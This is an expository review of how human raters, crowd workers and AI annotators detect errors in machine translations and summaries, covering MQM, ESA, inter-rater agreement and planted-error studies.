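An MQM rater reads the source and the translation in the context of the whole text. For each error, the rater marks the wrong words and chooses a type from a list and a severity. The guidelines that Almaghout and colleagues used group most types under accuracy, fluency, style and local conventions such as date formats. Writing "will" where the source means "may" would be a mistranslation, and leaving out an exception would be an omission, both of which fall under accuracy. The core MQM list has 36 subcategories and the full version has about 200. Popov, Negodin and colleagues (2025) argue in *Refined Assessment for Translation Evaluation* that lists this long force raters to make arbitrary choices.

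Severity is harder to judge for subtle changes. Under the same guidelines, a major error may confuse or mislead the reader because of a "significant change in meaning". A minor error causes no loss of meaning, but readers would notice it or find the text less appealing. Using "will" instead of "may" fits neither description well. It changes the meaning, so it shouldn't be minor, but a rater might not consider the change significant. The severity could reasonably differ between a drug leaflet and a film review.

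The standard formula then turns the marks into a penalty, where lower is better:

MQM penalty = 5 × major errors + 1 × minor errors + 0.1 × punctuation errors

Suppose a translated paragraph has "will" instead of "may", two clumsy phrases and a misplaced comma. Under the guidelines, the change from "may" to "will" should count as a major error. Three raters could score the paragraph as follows.

| What the rater does | Calculation | Penalty |
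|---|---|---|
| Marks everything, with the changed verb as major | 5 + 2 + 0.1 | 7.1 |
| Marks everything, with the changed verb as minor | 1 + 2 + 0.1 | 3.1 |
| Misses the changed verb | 2 + 0.1 | 2.1 |

If a rater misses one word, the penalty falls by 70%. Noticing the error but marking it as minor lowers the penalty nearly as much, by 56%. The total also doesn't show which kinds of errors occurred, since a paragraph with seven clumsy phrases and a misplaced comma also scores 7.1. Because the formula ignores length, a paragraph twice as long with the same error rate gets twice the penalty.

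The weights of 5 and 1 roughly match how raters judge errors. When Kocmi and colleagues had raters mark errors and also give an overall score, the weights that best predicted the score were 4.8 for a major error and 1 for a minor one.

### What ESA drops

MQM is slow, and raters trained in it can cost twice as much as translators or bilingual speakers. Kocmi and colleagues proposed ESA as a cheaper alternative. ESA raters mark each error and label it major or minor, but don't choose its type. If the translation leaves something out, they mark a "missing" tag at the end of the text. They then score the whole segment, usually a paragraph, from 0 to 100 on a slider with guide points such as "most meaning preserved" at 66.

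Systems are ranked by the rater's own score, not by a sum over the marked errors. A rater who has highlighted the errors and can still see them should score more carefully than one who scores without marking errors first. In one of the study's examples, a German translation of "I've entered the burrata dimension" used the verb for entering data. The rater marked that verb as an error and gave the segment a score of 70.

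Dropping the error types saves time but makes the record less useful for studying meaning changes. "Major" in ESA also covers text that is merely difficult to read, so counting major errors doesn't measure how often the meaning changed. Someone would have to go back and classify the marks to determine that.

### A sevenfold difference under the same scheme

Kocmi and colleagues tested ESA on English-to-German translations from WMT's 2023 contest, made by 12 systems and one human. WMT already had MQM marks for these translations. They hired professionals with MQM experience to mark a sample again with MQM, and two other groups to rate the same sample with ESA.

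| Raters | Scheme | Errors marked per segment | Share major |
|---|---|---|---|
| WMT's original raters | MQM | 3.37 | 33% |
| Newly hired MQM professionals | MQM | 0.53 | 33% |
| Bilingual speakers | ESA | 0.45 | 37% |
| Translators | ESA | 1.00 | 32% |

The two MQM groups had the same kind of training and judged the same translations, but one marked more than six times as many errors as the other (the paper rounds this to seven). The average penalty was 7.1 with the first group and 1.2 with the second. Kocmi and colleagues attribute the gap mainly to differences between the groups, although the software and document order also differed. Whatever the cause, readers can learn little about a translation from its error count per segment unless they know who marked the errors.

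The researchers also planted obvious errors by replacing part of some translations with random words, so that a sentence about postponing a meeting ended in "squirrels tense". MQM raters marked 76% of these passages and ESA raters marked 56%. The ESA raters probably noticed more than they marked, because they scored the damaged version lower than the original 86% of the time. Assuming that raters who noticed nothing still scored the damaged version lower half the time by chance, the 86% figure implies that ESA raters noticed about 72% of the damage. A missing mark in ESA therefore doesn't prove that the rater missed the error. Still, professionals left at least 24% of these passages unmarked, and they would presumably leave a larger share of altered qualifiers unmarked.

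Popov and colleagues found a similar gap between groups in English-to-Russian translations from WMT's 2024 contest. WMT's raters used ESA and marked 0.65 errors per segment, with a median time of 34 seconds. Evaluators at the technology company Yandex also used ESA, but took about two and a half minutes and marked 3.34 errors. Thirteen professional translators used the researchers' own scheme, RATE, which has five levels of severity and separate scores for accuracy and fluency. They took more than six minutes and marked 4.66 errors.

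Fussiness about style can't easily explain why Yandex's raters marked more errors than WMT's, because major errors also rose, from 0.22 per segment to 1.68. The professional translators found hardly any more major errors (1.74), and most of their additional marks were minor. The study can't separate the effect of time from that of skill, because the groups differed in both.

### How far professionals agree

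The most detailed figures on agreement come from an October 2026 study by Almaghout and colleagues at Apple, which compared independent sets of human marks on three collections: MQM marks from WMT's 2023 contest in two language pairs, new MQM marks on web text in 70 language pairs, and ESA marks from WMT's 2025 contest. The table gives the F1 score between human raters. In the rows on severity and type, marks match only if they overlap and the raters chose the same severity or type.

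| What has to match | WMT23 (MQM) | 70 language pairs (MQM) | WMT25 (ESA) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any overlap between marks | 0.51 | 0.36 | 0.45 |
| The marked characters | 0.43 | 0.28 | 0.43 |
| Major errors | 0.45 | 0.20 | 0.32 |
| Minor errors | 0.33 | 0.27 | 0.23 |
| Mistranslation | 0.37 | 0.29 | – |
| Omission | 0.36 | 0.24 | 0.20 |
| Error-free segments | 0.10 | 0.18 | 0.47 |

Most subtle meaning changes would fall under mistranslation or omission. For each type, only a little over a third of one rater's marks in the WMT23 data matched another rater's. Both types also include gross errors, such as a wrong noun or a missing sentence, so agreement on subtle changes alone could be even lower.

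Raters hardly ever agreed that a WMT23 segment was free of errors. The English segments averaged 144 words, so one rater could easily find a small error that another let pass. One rater's "error-free" label on a paragraph that long is therefore weak evidence that the paragraph is faithful.

Raters agreed more on major errors than on minor ones in both WMT collections, but less in the 70 language pairs. A project therefore can't assume that raters will at least agree on the major errors. The study doesn't explain the reversal.

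On the WMT23 data and in nearly all of the 70 language pairs, Krippendorff's alpha for the overall MQM scores was below 0.667, a common minimum for drawing even tentative conclusions. The exceptions included translation from Russian and Chinese into English. Agreement was lowest in the 32 pairs that didn't involve English, and it was also near zero or negative for English to Hindi and English to Thai. Almaghout and colleagues caution that 0.667 may be an unrealistic standard for work this subjective.

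### AI annotators on the same task

Almaghout and colleagues also gave the guidelines to four AI models: Gemini 2.5 Flash, GPT-OSS-120B, DeepSeek-V3.1 and Qwen3.5-397B. None was among the leading models by the time the study appeared. The models' marks overlapped with human marks at an F1 of 0.39 to 0.44 on the WMT23 data, compared with 0.51 between humans. The gap was wider for minor errors, where the models scored 0.12 to 0.17 and humans 0.33. The gap was small for mistranslations, where GPT-OSS-120B matched the human figure of 0.37.

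In the 70 language pairs, Gemini's ratings sometimes matched human ratings better than human ratings matched each other. Its F1 for major errors was 0.24, against 0.20 between humans. For overall scores, its agreement with human raters was significantly higher than agreement between humans in 25 pairs and significantly lower in 7. But 20 of those 25 were pairs without English, where the human raters agreed least. Almaghout and colleagues warn against concluding that a model can replace people just because it beats a weak human baseline. They suggest using models to find faulty ratings instead. For Hindi and Thai, for instance, Gemini agreed much better with one set of human ratings than with the other, which suggests a problem with one of the sets.

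Newer systems are better at locating errors. *Beyond Prompts* (2026) presents ORBIT, a family of AI evaluators whose strongest version marks error spans as well as expert human annotators do, at roughly a twentieth of the cost. But these evaluators are still scored against experts' marks, so a model would lose credit for finding an error the experts missed.

### WMT's results in 2025 and 2026

As translation systems improve, errors become rarer, which probably makes the remaining ones harder to catch. *North Small Translate* (2026), a report on a Cohere translation model, describes WMT's 2024 test as nearly solved for widely used languages. *Findings of the WMT25 General Machine Translation Shared Task* (Kocmi, Artemova and colleagues, 2025) explains that the organisers chose harder texts in several domains for the 2025 test. Raters used ESA for 14 language pairs and MQM for the other two.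 Two people rated each ESA segment, and every ESA rater for a language completed the same control task so that the organisers could compare raters.

On the control tasks, the correlation between raters' scores ranged from 0.17 for English to Maasai to 0.96 for English to Egyptian Arabic. Neither speed nor the number of marked errors predicted it. Almaghout and colleagues traced the high Arabic figure to the language variety used. About 60% of the translations were in Modern Standard Arabic instead of Egyptian Arabic, and the raters gave those a zero, as instructed. The AI models had the same instruction but gave them high scores. The high correlation therefore shows that raters can recognise the wrong variety of a language, but not that they would notice a missing qualifier.

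*Findings of the WMT25 Shared Task on Automated Translation Evaluation Systems* (Lavie, Hanneman and colleagues, 2025) compared where the two ESA raters placed their marks, counting matching characters and giving half credit if the severity differed. F1 averaged 47%, with a low of 12% for English to Japanese and a high of 93% for English to Maasai. Maasai had the worst agreement on scores, and its high F1 probably reflects how often the translations were so bad that both raters marked the entire segment. The automatic systems in the contest averaged only 9% to 13%, well below what *Beyond Prompts* reported a year later.

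The 2026 contest produced a much larger record. *In the Blind* (Kanojia, Lo and colleagues, 2026) analysed the public release and counted 561,481 errors marked by 383 raters across 48 systems, 49.1% of them major. Human translations written from scratch ranked first overall but still averaged 1.22 marked errors per segment, 0.30 of them major.

### Why the marks overlap so little

Two raters can mark a translation differently because one missed an error, because they drew its boundaries differently, or because they disagree about whether it is an error. Only the first is a failure of detection, so it matters how much of the disagreement comes from each.

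If two raters each found a random half of the errors, marked them identically and marked nothing else, half of each rater's marks would match the other's. F1 would then be 0.5, the same as their hit rate. If real raters behaved like this, the WMT23 figure of 0.51 would mean that professionals miss about half of all errors. The true hit rate would be lower if raters tend to miss the same errors. For example, if neither rater can detect 40 of 100 errors and each finds a random half of the other 60, F1 is still 0.5 but the hit rate is only 0.3. Disagreements about error boundaries or about what counts as an error would make the true hit rate higher than F1 suggests, because they lower F1 even when neither rater misses anything.

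Differences in where raters start and end a marked error seem to explain little of their disagreement. Even under the lenient measure, which counts any overlap as a match, F1 on the WMT23 data was only 0.51. Comparing the exact characters lowered it to 0.43, and on the WMT25 data the two measures differed by just 0.02. The lenient measure can still miss agreement, since two raters who both noticed a misplaced "only" could mark parts of the sentence that don't overlap. Omissions in ESA mostly avoid this problem because raters mark the same tag for anything missing, yet agreement on them was just 0.20.

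The evidence for missed errors is stronger. In the study that introduced ESA, WMT's original raters had marked 89% of the places that the newly hired MQM professionals marked, while the new group marked only 32% of the places that WMT's raters had. Some of that 89% is coincidence, because WMT's raters marked much more text. Even so, the new group seems to have found mostly a subset of the same errors. If the two groups had conflicting standards, each would have marked many things that the other accepted. The new group could have missed the remaining errors or chosen not to mark them. Kocmi and colleagues suspect that MQM raters skip some minor errors to save time.

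Raters also repeated the work two months later. The same MQM rater marked overlapping errors on both occasions in only 29% of cases. Lapses of attention and borderline decisions are more likely explanations than a change in raters' standards for what counts as an error, which probably wouldn't shift that much in two months.

Differences of opinion clearly contribute to the disagreement too. On the WMT23 data, F1 was 0.19 for awkward style and 0.07 for wording "inappropriate for context", two categories where taste matters more than it does for mistranslation. Opinions also differ about severity. When Kocmi and colleagues compared the two MQM groups, marks overlapped in 50% of cases, but overlapped with the same severity in only 24%. When both raters spot a meaning change, one can therefore deduct 5 points for it and the other 1 point.

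None of these studies measures the exact share of each cause. To do that, researchers would need to show raters each other's marks and ask whether they had overlooked the error or rejected it. Re-annotation, in which a rater revises an existing set of marks, comes close. Side-by-side MQM and the method in *Contrastive ESA* (2026) instead have raters judge several translations together.

### Stable rankings from unstable judgements

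WMT uses these ratings to publish rankings of systems, and the rankings are far more consistent than the ratings. In the ESA study, the ESA scores and the WMT raters' MQM scores ranked 74 of 78 system pairs (94.9%) in the same order. For individual segments, the rank correlation between the two sets of scores was only about 0.2.

*Hy-MT3* (2026), a technical report from the Chinese company Tencent, illustrates how noisy single scores are. Ten professional annotators each scored 651 translations between Chinese and English from 0 to 100. Their scores for the same translation had an average standard deviation of 15.6 points. When their scores were used to judge which of two translations was better, the judgments matched a reference ranking only 54.7% of the time, even though translation experts had built that ranking by revising the same annotators' scores.

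Now suppose that one system really is 5 points better than another. If a rater's random error has a standard deviation of 15.6 points, a single score for each system puts the better one ahead with probability

Φ(5 ÷ (15.6 × √2)) ≈ 59%

WMT25 collected about 400 ratings per system for most language pairs. Averaging 400 scores divides the random error by √400, or 20, reducing it to about 0.8 points. The better system then scores higher almost every time. With a true gap of only 1 point, it scores higher about 82% of the time, which is why WMT groups systems that it can't reliably tell apart.

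Noisier raters produce coarser groups. Popov and colleagues compared eight strong translators, seven systems and a human, using the scores from each of their three groups of raters. WMT's raters separated them into two groups, Yandex's evaluators into six and the professional translators into seven. All three sets of raters put the same three systems at the bottom in the same order. The human translation came third with the first two sets and first with the professionals, so the order at the top depended partly on who did the rating. (One of the eight systems was Yandex's own, which finished fourth or fifth each time.)

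How organisers average scores can also change the ranking. Kanojia and colleagues' system in the 2026 contest ranked 13th of 44 when they averaged over segments, but 20th when they averaged within each document first. Each transcript of a spoken video counted as one segment, while a software document could contain dozens. Speech, where their system did worst, therefore made up 20% of the segments but 66% of the documents. The same change in averaging moved human translators who had corrected machine output from eighth to second.

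Averaging can't correct for errors that all raters tend to miss. If raters miss the same proportion of every system's errors, the measured differences between systems shrink but the ranking stays the same. The ranking can reverse when one system's errors are harder to see. Suppose that, in 100 paragraphs, a clumsy system makes 10 obvious changes in meaning and a fluent one makes 15 subtle changes. Raters who catch 90% of the obvious changes and 40% of the subtle ones will record 9 errors for the clumsy system and 6 for the fluent one, so the fluent system will rank higher even though it changed the meaning more often.

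## Crowd workers compared with professional raters

Professional translators are expensive, so many projects use crowd workers, who do short paid tasks through online marketplaces such as Amazon Mechanical Turk. Professionals usually know the languages or the subject better and have training in finding errors. Clients hire professionals for their experience and references, but often admit crowd workers based on their approval rate, the share of past tasks that earlier clients accepted. A worker can have a high approval rate even if those clients paid for the work without checking it.

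Professional raters and crowd workers can earn similar hourly pay but have different incentives. In *LONGEVAL*, a study of how people check long summaries, Krishna, Bransom and colleagues (2023) paid most of their freelance writers $15 to $16.50 an hour. In *Investigating Crowdsourcing Protocols for Evaluating the Factual Consistency of Summaries*, Tang, Fabbri and colleagues (2021) paid crowd workers $5 for a batch of 20 summaries, expecting this to work out at $15 an hour. The freelancers were paid for the time they took, while a crowd worker who rushed through a 20-minute batch in ten minutes would have doubled their hourly pay.

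None of the studies below varies these factors one at a time, so a gap between crowd and professional ratings could come from any of them.

### Professionals re-rate WMT's 2020 contest

Freitag, Foster and colleagues (2021), in *Experts, Errors, and Context*, hired professional translators to rate translations that the organisers of WMT's 2020 contest had already ranked. The study covered ten sets of translations from English to German, including three produced by people, and ten from Chinese to English, including two produced by people.

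For each language pair, six professionals marked errors with MQM and another six scored every segment from 0 to 6. Crowd workers used the same scale and could see the source and the whole document. Freitag and colleagues treated the MQM scores as the standard. The table shows how often, across all possible pairs of systems, each group of raters put the two systems in the same order as MQM did. Random rankings would match about half the time.

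| Ratings | English to German: pairs in MQM's order | Places of the human translations | Chinese to English: pairs in MQM's order | Places of the human translations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WMT's original raters | 29 of 45 | 1st, 4th, 10th | 18 of 36 | 9th of 9 |
| Crowd workers, 0 to 6 | 41 of 45 | 1st, 2nd, 5th | 27 of 45 | 2nd, 7th |
| Professionals, 0 to 6 | 44 of 45 | 1st, 2nd, 3rd | 44 of 45 | 1st, 2nd |

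Both groups of professionals ranked every human translation above every machine translation. WMT's raters ranked one human translation into German last, and did the same with the only human translation into English that they scored.

WMT's original ratings are a poor test of crowd workers' reliability, though people often cite this study as proof that crowd ratings are unreliable. For English to German, WMT used a mix of researchers and translators, and actual crowd workers' ratings were much closer to the professionals' than that group's were. For Chinese to English, WMT did use crowd workers, but they compared each output with a reference translation and never saw the source.

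The comparison is fairer between the two groups who used the 0 to 6 scale. The crowd did well on German and poorly on Chinese. Crowd workers also spread their scores much less, with German averages for the best and worst systems differing by 0.46 points, compared with 1.84 for the professionals. For Chinese, the crowd's range was only 0.28 points, so chance could easily have reordered systems in the middle, especially since each segment had one crowd rating and three professional ones.

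Linguists produced one of the German translations by paraphrasing an existing one as freely as they could, changing the words and sentence structure but keeping the meaning. WMT's raters ranked it last. The professionals ranked it third, with an average MQM penalty of 1.41, compared with 2.02 for the best machine translation system. Freitag and colleagues conclude that crowd workers prefer literal translations because they are easy to check. A rater who relies on literalness will wrongly flag harmless rewording, and may also accept a translation that follows the source closely but gets one word wrong.

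In the contest's German results, machine translations had 4.3 times the penalty of human translations for mistranslation, but only 2.1 times the penalty for fluency errors. A rater who let mistranslations pass and judged mainly by how well the text read would have seen a much smaller difference between the two.

The professionals also differed in strictness. On the Chinese texts, the strictest MQM rater gave an average penalty of 6.27 and the most lenient gave 3.50, although all six had similar workloads.

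### Why automatic metrics did better than WMT's raters

Professionals can be expected to agree with other professionals, so automatic metrics, programs that mostly score a translation by comparing it with a human reference, provide a more independent check. For English to German, metric scores had an average correlation of 0.88 with the human scores from MQM and 0.54 with those from WMT. For Chinese to English, the figures were 0.55 and 0.32. Almost every metric also matched the MQM ranking better than the WMT human ratings did.

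Consistency probably explains much of this. A metric applies the same rule to every segment from every system. WMT's raters scored different documents for different systems and gave less than one usable rating per segment on average, so a system could score lower because it happened to get harder documents or stricter raters.

But the metrics failed to identify good human translations. When Freitag and colleagues added human translations to the systems being ranked, the metrics' average rank correlation with MQM fell from 0.64 to 0.12 for German, and from 0.44 to 0.16 for Chinese. Simple metrics that compare surface wording were also an exception to the general pattern, because for Chinese to English they agreed better with WMT's crowd (0.51) than with the professionals (0.34). That crowd was also comparing each output with a reference, so both may have given higher scores to outputs worded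 like the reference.

### The dispute over human parity

In 2018, researchers at Microsoft announced that their system translated Chinese news into English as well as people did. Their paper, *Achieving Human Parity on Automatic Chinese to English News Translation* (Hassan, Aue and colleagues, 2018), defined human parity as no statistically significant difference between the scores of human and machine translations. Bilingual crowd workers scored single sentences, and their scores showed no such difference. This definition is easier to meet with worse raters, because noisy scores can hide a real difference.

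Läubli, Sennrich and Volk (2018), in *Has Machine Translation Achieved Human Parity?*, gave the same translations to professional translators with an average of 13.7 years' experience. When judging the accuracy of single sentences, they preferred the machine translation 49.5% of the time and the human translation 41.4%, which was not a significant difference. When judging whole articles, they preferred the machine translation 37% of the time and the human translation 52%, which was significant. Hiring professionals changed the verdict on accuracy only when they could see the whole document.

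In one article, the machine gave a single app three different names, including "WeChat Move" and "Twitter Move Car". A rater who sees only one sentence can miss the inconsistency. Raters may also need context to detect subtle meaning changes, for instance when a summary drops an exception that the source stated two paragraphs earlier.

*Attaining the Unattainable?* (Toral, Castilho and colleagues, 2018) compared professional translators with non-experts. *A Set of Recommendations for Assessing Human–Machine Parity in Language Translation* (Läubli, Castilho and colleagues, 2020) combines that project with another and gives the details. Two professional translators and three language-technology researchers who were native speakers of Chinese ranked one human and two machine translations of each of 299 sentences. They could also see the source sentences immediately before and after each sentence.

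Both groups ranked the human translation first, but its lead was statistically significant only among the professionals. The professionals also agreed with each other more, with a kappa of 0.25 against 0.13. With five raters in total, this is thin evidence about professionals in general. It does suggest that knowing the source language is not enough, since the researchers knew it well. (Some earlier studies had counted machine translation researchers as the experts, so readers need to check what the word means in each paper.)

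The professionals did respond to missing content. Läubli and colleagues ordered a second human translation, which an agency had heavily edited for fluency. In a sample of 150 sentences, the second translation left out words that carried meaning in 62, compared with 22 for the first human translation and 34 for the machine translation. For example, it omitted "recently" from a sentence about meetings between Apple and the retailer Suning. When professionals compared the accuracy of single sentences in the two human translations, they preferred the first 57% of the time and the second 33%. They evidently did not judge by fluency alone, though this preference doesn't show which omissions they noticed.

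Later results varied by language. *Reassessing Claims of Human Parity and Super-Human Performance in Machine Translation* (Toral, 2020) rechecked claims from WMT's 2019 contest. For English to Russian, both translators (42% to 34%) and non-translators (46% to 36%) preferred the human translation. For German to English, two translators found the machine translation as good as WMT's reference translation, and the one non-translator preferred the machine translation.

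These systems date from 2017 to 2020, and their errors could be glaring. One translated the name of a Buddhist festival as "Python Cultural Festival". Current systems make fewer mistakes of this kind, although human translators still came first in WMT's 2026 contest.

### Planted errors in story summaries

Unlike anyone in the translation parity dispute, Krishna and colleagues knew the right answers in advance, because they had altered human-written summaries of science fiction stories of about 5,000 words. They changed half of the clauses they tested by swapping a name or similar detail or adding a negation. Raters then decided whether the story supported each clause.

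Mechanical Turk workers were right 62% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing, and had a Fleiss' kappa of 0.15. Freelancers with professional writing experience were right 90% of the time, with a kappa of 0.71. If each group made errors equally often on altered and unaltered clauses, d′ would be about 0.6 for the Mechanical Turk workers and 2.6 for the freelancers.

The crowd workers may, however, have missed changes more often than they raised false alarms. An accuracy of 62% is compatible with a hit rate as low as 24%, if they raised no false alarms. Their kappa is some evidence of this imbalance. It would be only about 0.06 if their errors were independent and balanced between the two kinds, but 0.14, close to the observed figure, if they caught 24% of the changes and flagged nothing else. The kappa could also be higher because the workers found the same clauses difficult.

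How the raters were selected also affects the comparison. The crowd workers had Mechanical Turk's "Master" qualification and approval rates of at least 90%, neither of which tests whether someone can find errors in a summary. Krishna and colleagues tested nine freelancers on this skill and hired the six who scored 85% or better. If the freelancers' 90% figure describes only those six, the screening guaranteed that it would be at least 85%.

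A swapped name also contradicts the story outright. Neither group's score predicts how often it would notice "may" becoming "will".

### Experts who disagreed at first

In *SummEval* (Fabbri, Kryściński and colleagues, 2020), expert raters did not agree well at first. Five crowd workers and three experts rated summaries of 100 news articles from 16 systems released between 2017 and 2019. They scored each summary from 1 to 5 for coherence, factual consistency with the article, fluency and relevance. The experts had all written about summarisation, two in conference papers and one in a senior thesis.

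In the first round, the experts' alpha was 0.41, lower than the crowd's 0.49. The experts then reviewed scores that differed by more than two points, and their alpha rose to 0.71. They could see each other's scores during this review, so they may have corrected oversights, moved towards their colleagues' opinions, or both.

Crowd workers' higher agreement in the first round doesn't show that they rated better, because their average scores had almost no correlation with the experts'. They tended to give a summary similar scores for all four qualities, as if they were rating an overall impression four times. For example, one summary of a story about a palace guard who slipped stated that the incident was "caught on a manhole cover". Another got the facts right but contained the phrase "camera camera camera".

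| Summary | Experts: consistency | Crowd: consistency | Experts: fluency | Crowd: fluency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Incident "caught on a manhole cover" | 2.0 | 3.4 | 4.7 | 3.4 |
| "Camera camera camera" | 5.0 | 3.2 | 1.7 | 2.8 |

The crowd workers gave the factually wrong summary a higher consistency score than the accurate one, apparently because the accurate one was clumsily repetitive. If this is typical, such raters could easily miss an altered qualifier in a fluent summary.

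The experts gave most systems an average above 4.6 out of 5 for consistency, so their scores varied little between systems. This may partly explain why the crowd's scores did not correlate with theirs.

### Better questions and stricter screening

Older studies found crowd workers good enough for rating translations. In 2009 Chris Callison-Burch reported that crowd workers' combined judgements were very similar to those of machine translation developers. In 2017 Yvette Graham and colleagues concluded that crowds could evaluate systems if organisers controlled the quality of the ratings, but they used translations from 2012. A careful reader needs little expertise to rank a visibly broken translation below one that isn't. Läubli and colleagues doubt that the older findings apply to later systems.

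Crowd workers can give more consistent judgments when they are asked a different question. Tang and colleagues recruited 350 Mechanical Turk workers to judge the factual consistency of news summaries from four models. Some workers rated each summary from 1 to 5, while others used best-worst scaling, in which the rater sees several summaries of the same article and picks the most and least factually consistent.

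The researchers split each method's judgments in half and measured how closely the models' scores from the two halves correlated. On summaries of CNN and Daily Mail articles, the correlation was 0.46 for ratings and 0.88 for best-worst scaling. Raters had given many of these summaries a 4 or 5, so making them choose the best and worst probably brought out differences that the ratings had hidden. On a second dataset, where the models differed more, the correlation was high for both methods (0.93 for ratings and 0.90 for best-worst scaling).

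Agreement on individual summaries remained poor. Best-worst scaling raised alpha from 0.04 to 0.16 on the CNN and Daily Mail summaries. Asking raters how far apart the best and worst summaries were, and weighting their choices accordingly, raised it to 0.29. When 43 workers repeated some of their work a week later, their ratings on the 5-point scale changed by an average of 0.92 points. Best-worst scaling can therefore help rank models, but a single choice is weak evidence about a single summary. Tang and colleagues had no known errors to check against, so raters who agreed with each other may still have missed the same changes.

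A qualification test can also screen crowd workers much more strictly than an approval rate. For *LLMs as Span Annotators*, researchers gave workers a tutorial and then a test on marking errors in weather forecasts, phone descriptions and football reports that AI models had written from data. Only 50 of the 230 people who took the test passed, though all had approval rates above 99%. The researchers later checked 108 of the marks made by workers who had passed and judged 45% fully correct.

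That figure understates how well the workers detected problems. In another 16% of the marks, they identified a real problem but gave it the wrong category, and 4% were partly correct, so about 65% pointed to something real. The task was also hard for the researchers, whose own marks on a shared sample reached an average F1 of only 0.44. However, the check covers only what workers marked, so it doesn't count the errors they missed.

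### Expertise, selection and effort

Expertise probably explains little of the gap in the story test, because anyone who reads English well can check a character's name against a story. The crowd's 62% would result if 30% of its answers were as good as the freelancers' and the other 70% were guesses. A screening test could remove people who guess, and paying by the hour would give the rest less reason to hurry. Most of the freelancers who answered a later questionnaire said they needed to read the whole source, which a crowd worker on a fixed fee per task has a financial reason to skip.

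Effort can help less in translation, because a rater who knows the source language only moderately well may be unable to tell a free but faithful translation from a wrong one, however long they look at it. Sheila Castilho and colleagues found in 2017 that crowd workers scored machine translations higher than professionals did and made very few corrections when asked to edit them. They argued that people without translation training may not notice subtle differences. Workers who wanted to finish quickly would also have left the text alone, so the result could reflect either lack of training or lack of effort.

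Professionals don't necessarily rate carefully either. In the ESA study, two groups with the same MQM training differed more from each other than translators did from bilingual speakers. I would therefore trust a rater's results on planted errors from the actual task more than their job title.

The value of specialist knowledge in medicine, law or science is harder to judge. The research on the Moses illusion found that experts miss fewer distorted facts in their own field. But an expert may also fill in a missing condition from memory without noticing that the text no longer states it. None of the studies above compared experts with trained lay raters at detecting subtle changes planted in specialist text.

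Krishna and colleagues come closest to this comparison, using summaries of biomedical papers. Three freelancers, two of them with PhDs in biomedical fields, gave each summary an overall score for correctness. Three others, with experience reading biomedical articles, judged the same summaries clause by clause. On a 100-point scale, scores for the same summary had an average standard deviation of 11.8 points in the first group and 7.3 in the second. The group with the PhDs agreed less, probably because an overall score leaves each rater to decide how much a single wrong clause matters.

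## Checking summaries and rewrites against their source

Translation raters usually compare one paragraph with another, but summary raters have to find the part of a much longer source that supports or contradicts each claim. In a rewrite of about the same length as the source, the matching passage is easier to find, but most of the wording has changed, so the rater has to decide which changes are harmless.

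### Where the check breaks down

Kryściński, McCann and colleagues (2019) point out in *Evaluating the Factual Consistency of Abstractive Text Summarization* that one summary sentence can draw on several source sentences, so finding a matching passage isn't always enough. In one of their examples, a CNN article reported that police could not yet extradite the mother of a quadriplegic man who had spent days in the woods. The next sentence named the person in custody as Nyia Parler, 41. A model's summary described Parler as the quadriplegic man. A rater who searches the article for the name, the age, the woods and the extradition will find all four, but will catch the error only by working out that Parler is the mother.

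The passage that shows a summary is wrong can also be far from the one the summary seems to match. *STORYSUMM* (Subbiah, Ladhak and colleagues, 2024) describes a story whose narrator asks a woman to be his valentine and reports that her heart was his. At the end, he stabs her and carves out her heart to eat. A summary described him as dreaming of finding love. Raters who checked the summary sentence by sentence passed it, although the mistake is obvious once someone points it out.

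Missing content is harder still to detect, because it gives the rater nothing to look up. If a summary states that staff may park here, and the source mentions an exception for Sundays two pages later, a rater who looks up the claim will find a sentence that supports it. To catch the omission, the rater has to go through the source's exceptions and qualifiers and check whether the summary keeps each one. *Adversarial Evaluation of Large Language Models for Patient-Friendly Radiology Report Summarization* (2026) suggests automating part of this with a rule that checks whether words for severity and body region are still present, and sends the summary to a person if they aren't. Two radiologists who checked summaries in that study reached an F1 of only 0.53 with each other, so specialist training doesn't make the task easy.

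### Three ways of checking the same summaries

Subbiah and colleagues tested how much the result depends on the checking procedure. Models from OpenAI and Anthropic wrote the study's 96 summaries of 32 short stories from Reddit. The stories averaged 767 words and the summaries 139, so a rater could easily read both in full. A summary counted as unfaithful if it misrepresented the story or included details the story didn't support. The models had made these errors on their own, unlike the errors planted for the LongEval study.

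In a first trial, four workers from Mechanical Turk judged each summary, and so did four freelancers from the hiring platform Upwork. If at least two of the four flagged a summary, it counted as unfaithful. The Mechanical Turk workers passed 97% of the summaries and the freelancers passed 64%. The researchers then dropped Mechanical Turk and compared three procedures:

- **Annotators.** Three Upwork freelancers judged every sentence and explained each error. A summary was unfaithful if at least two of them marked the same sentence.
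- **Experts.** Three of the researchers judged whole summaries, then discussed their disagreements until they settled on one label.
- **Hybrid.** GPT-4 listed possible errors, and three other freelancers accepted or rejected each suggestion before judging the summary.

The annotators flagged 35 summaries. The experts missed 11 of these but flagged 19 others. Subbiah and colleagues therefore built an expanded set of reference labels. They accepted the flags on all 54 summaries that either group had caught, and added 6 that only the hybrid procedure had caught, after checking its flags by hand.

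| Procedure | Summaries flagged | Found, of the 60 unfaithful | Missed | Wrong flags, of the 36 faithful |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Annotators | 35 | 35 (58%) | 25 | None, by definition |
| Experts | 43 | 43 (72%) | 17 | None, by definition |
| Hybrid | 65 | 50 (83%) | 10 | 15 (42%) |

The annotators' sentence labels had a Fleiss' kappa of 0.85, which most projects would accept as evidence of good data, yet they missed 25 of the 60 unfaithful summaries. The three experts initially all agreed on just 46% of the summaries, but after discussing them, they found more of the errors than the annotators did. The Mechanical Turk workers in the first trial flagged only about 3 summaries, so they caught at most 5% of the unfaithful ones by the same reference labels.

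The hybrid procedure found the most errors because GPT-4 pointed raters to details they might have skipped. In one story, a man turns a woman down and his husband then insults her. A summary attributed both actions to the same man, and only the hybrid raters caught the mistake. But they also accepted bad suggestions. GPT-4 flagged the description of a character called Hope as the victim of a curse, since the curse had targeted her father. The raters agreed that this was an error, although the story makes clear that she suffers from the curse too.

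Some errors probably escaped all three procedures. The annotators had flagged 24 of the 43 summaries that the experts flagged, or 56%. If they also found 56% of all unfaithful summaries, the 35 they flagged would imply a total of about 63. The real total would be higher if annotators and experts tended to overlook the same errors, which seems likely. But some of the 60 are debatable. One summary states as fact that a man was abducted from his car, when the story never places him in a car. Another says a stray dog is named Tomorrow, which readers are meant to recognise as the dog's own misunderstanding. Fiction leaves more room for interpretation than contracts or drug labels, so raters may miss fewer errors in summaries of those documents.

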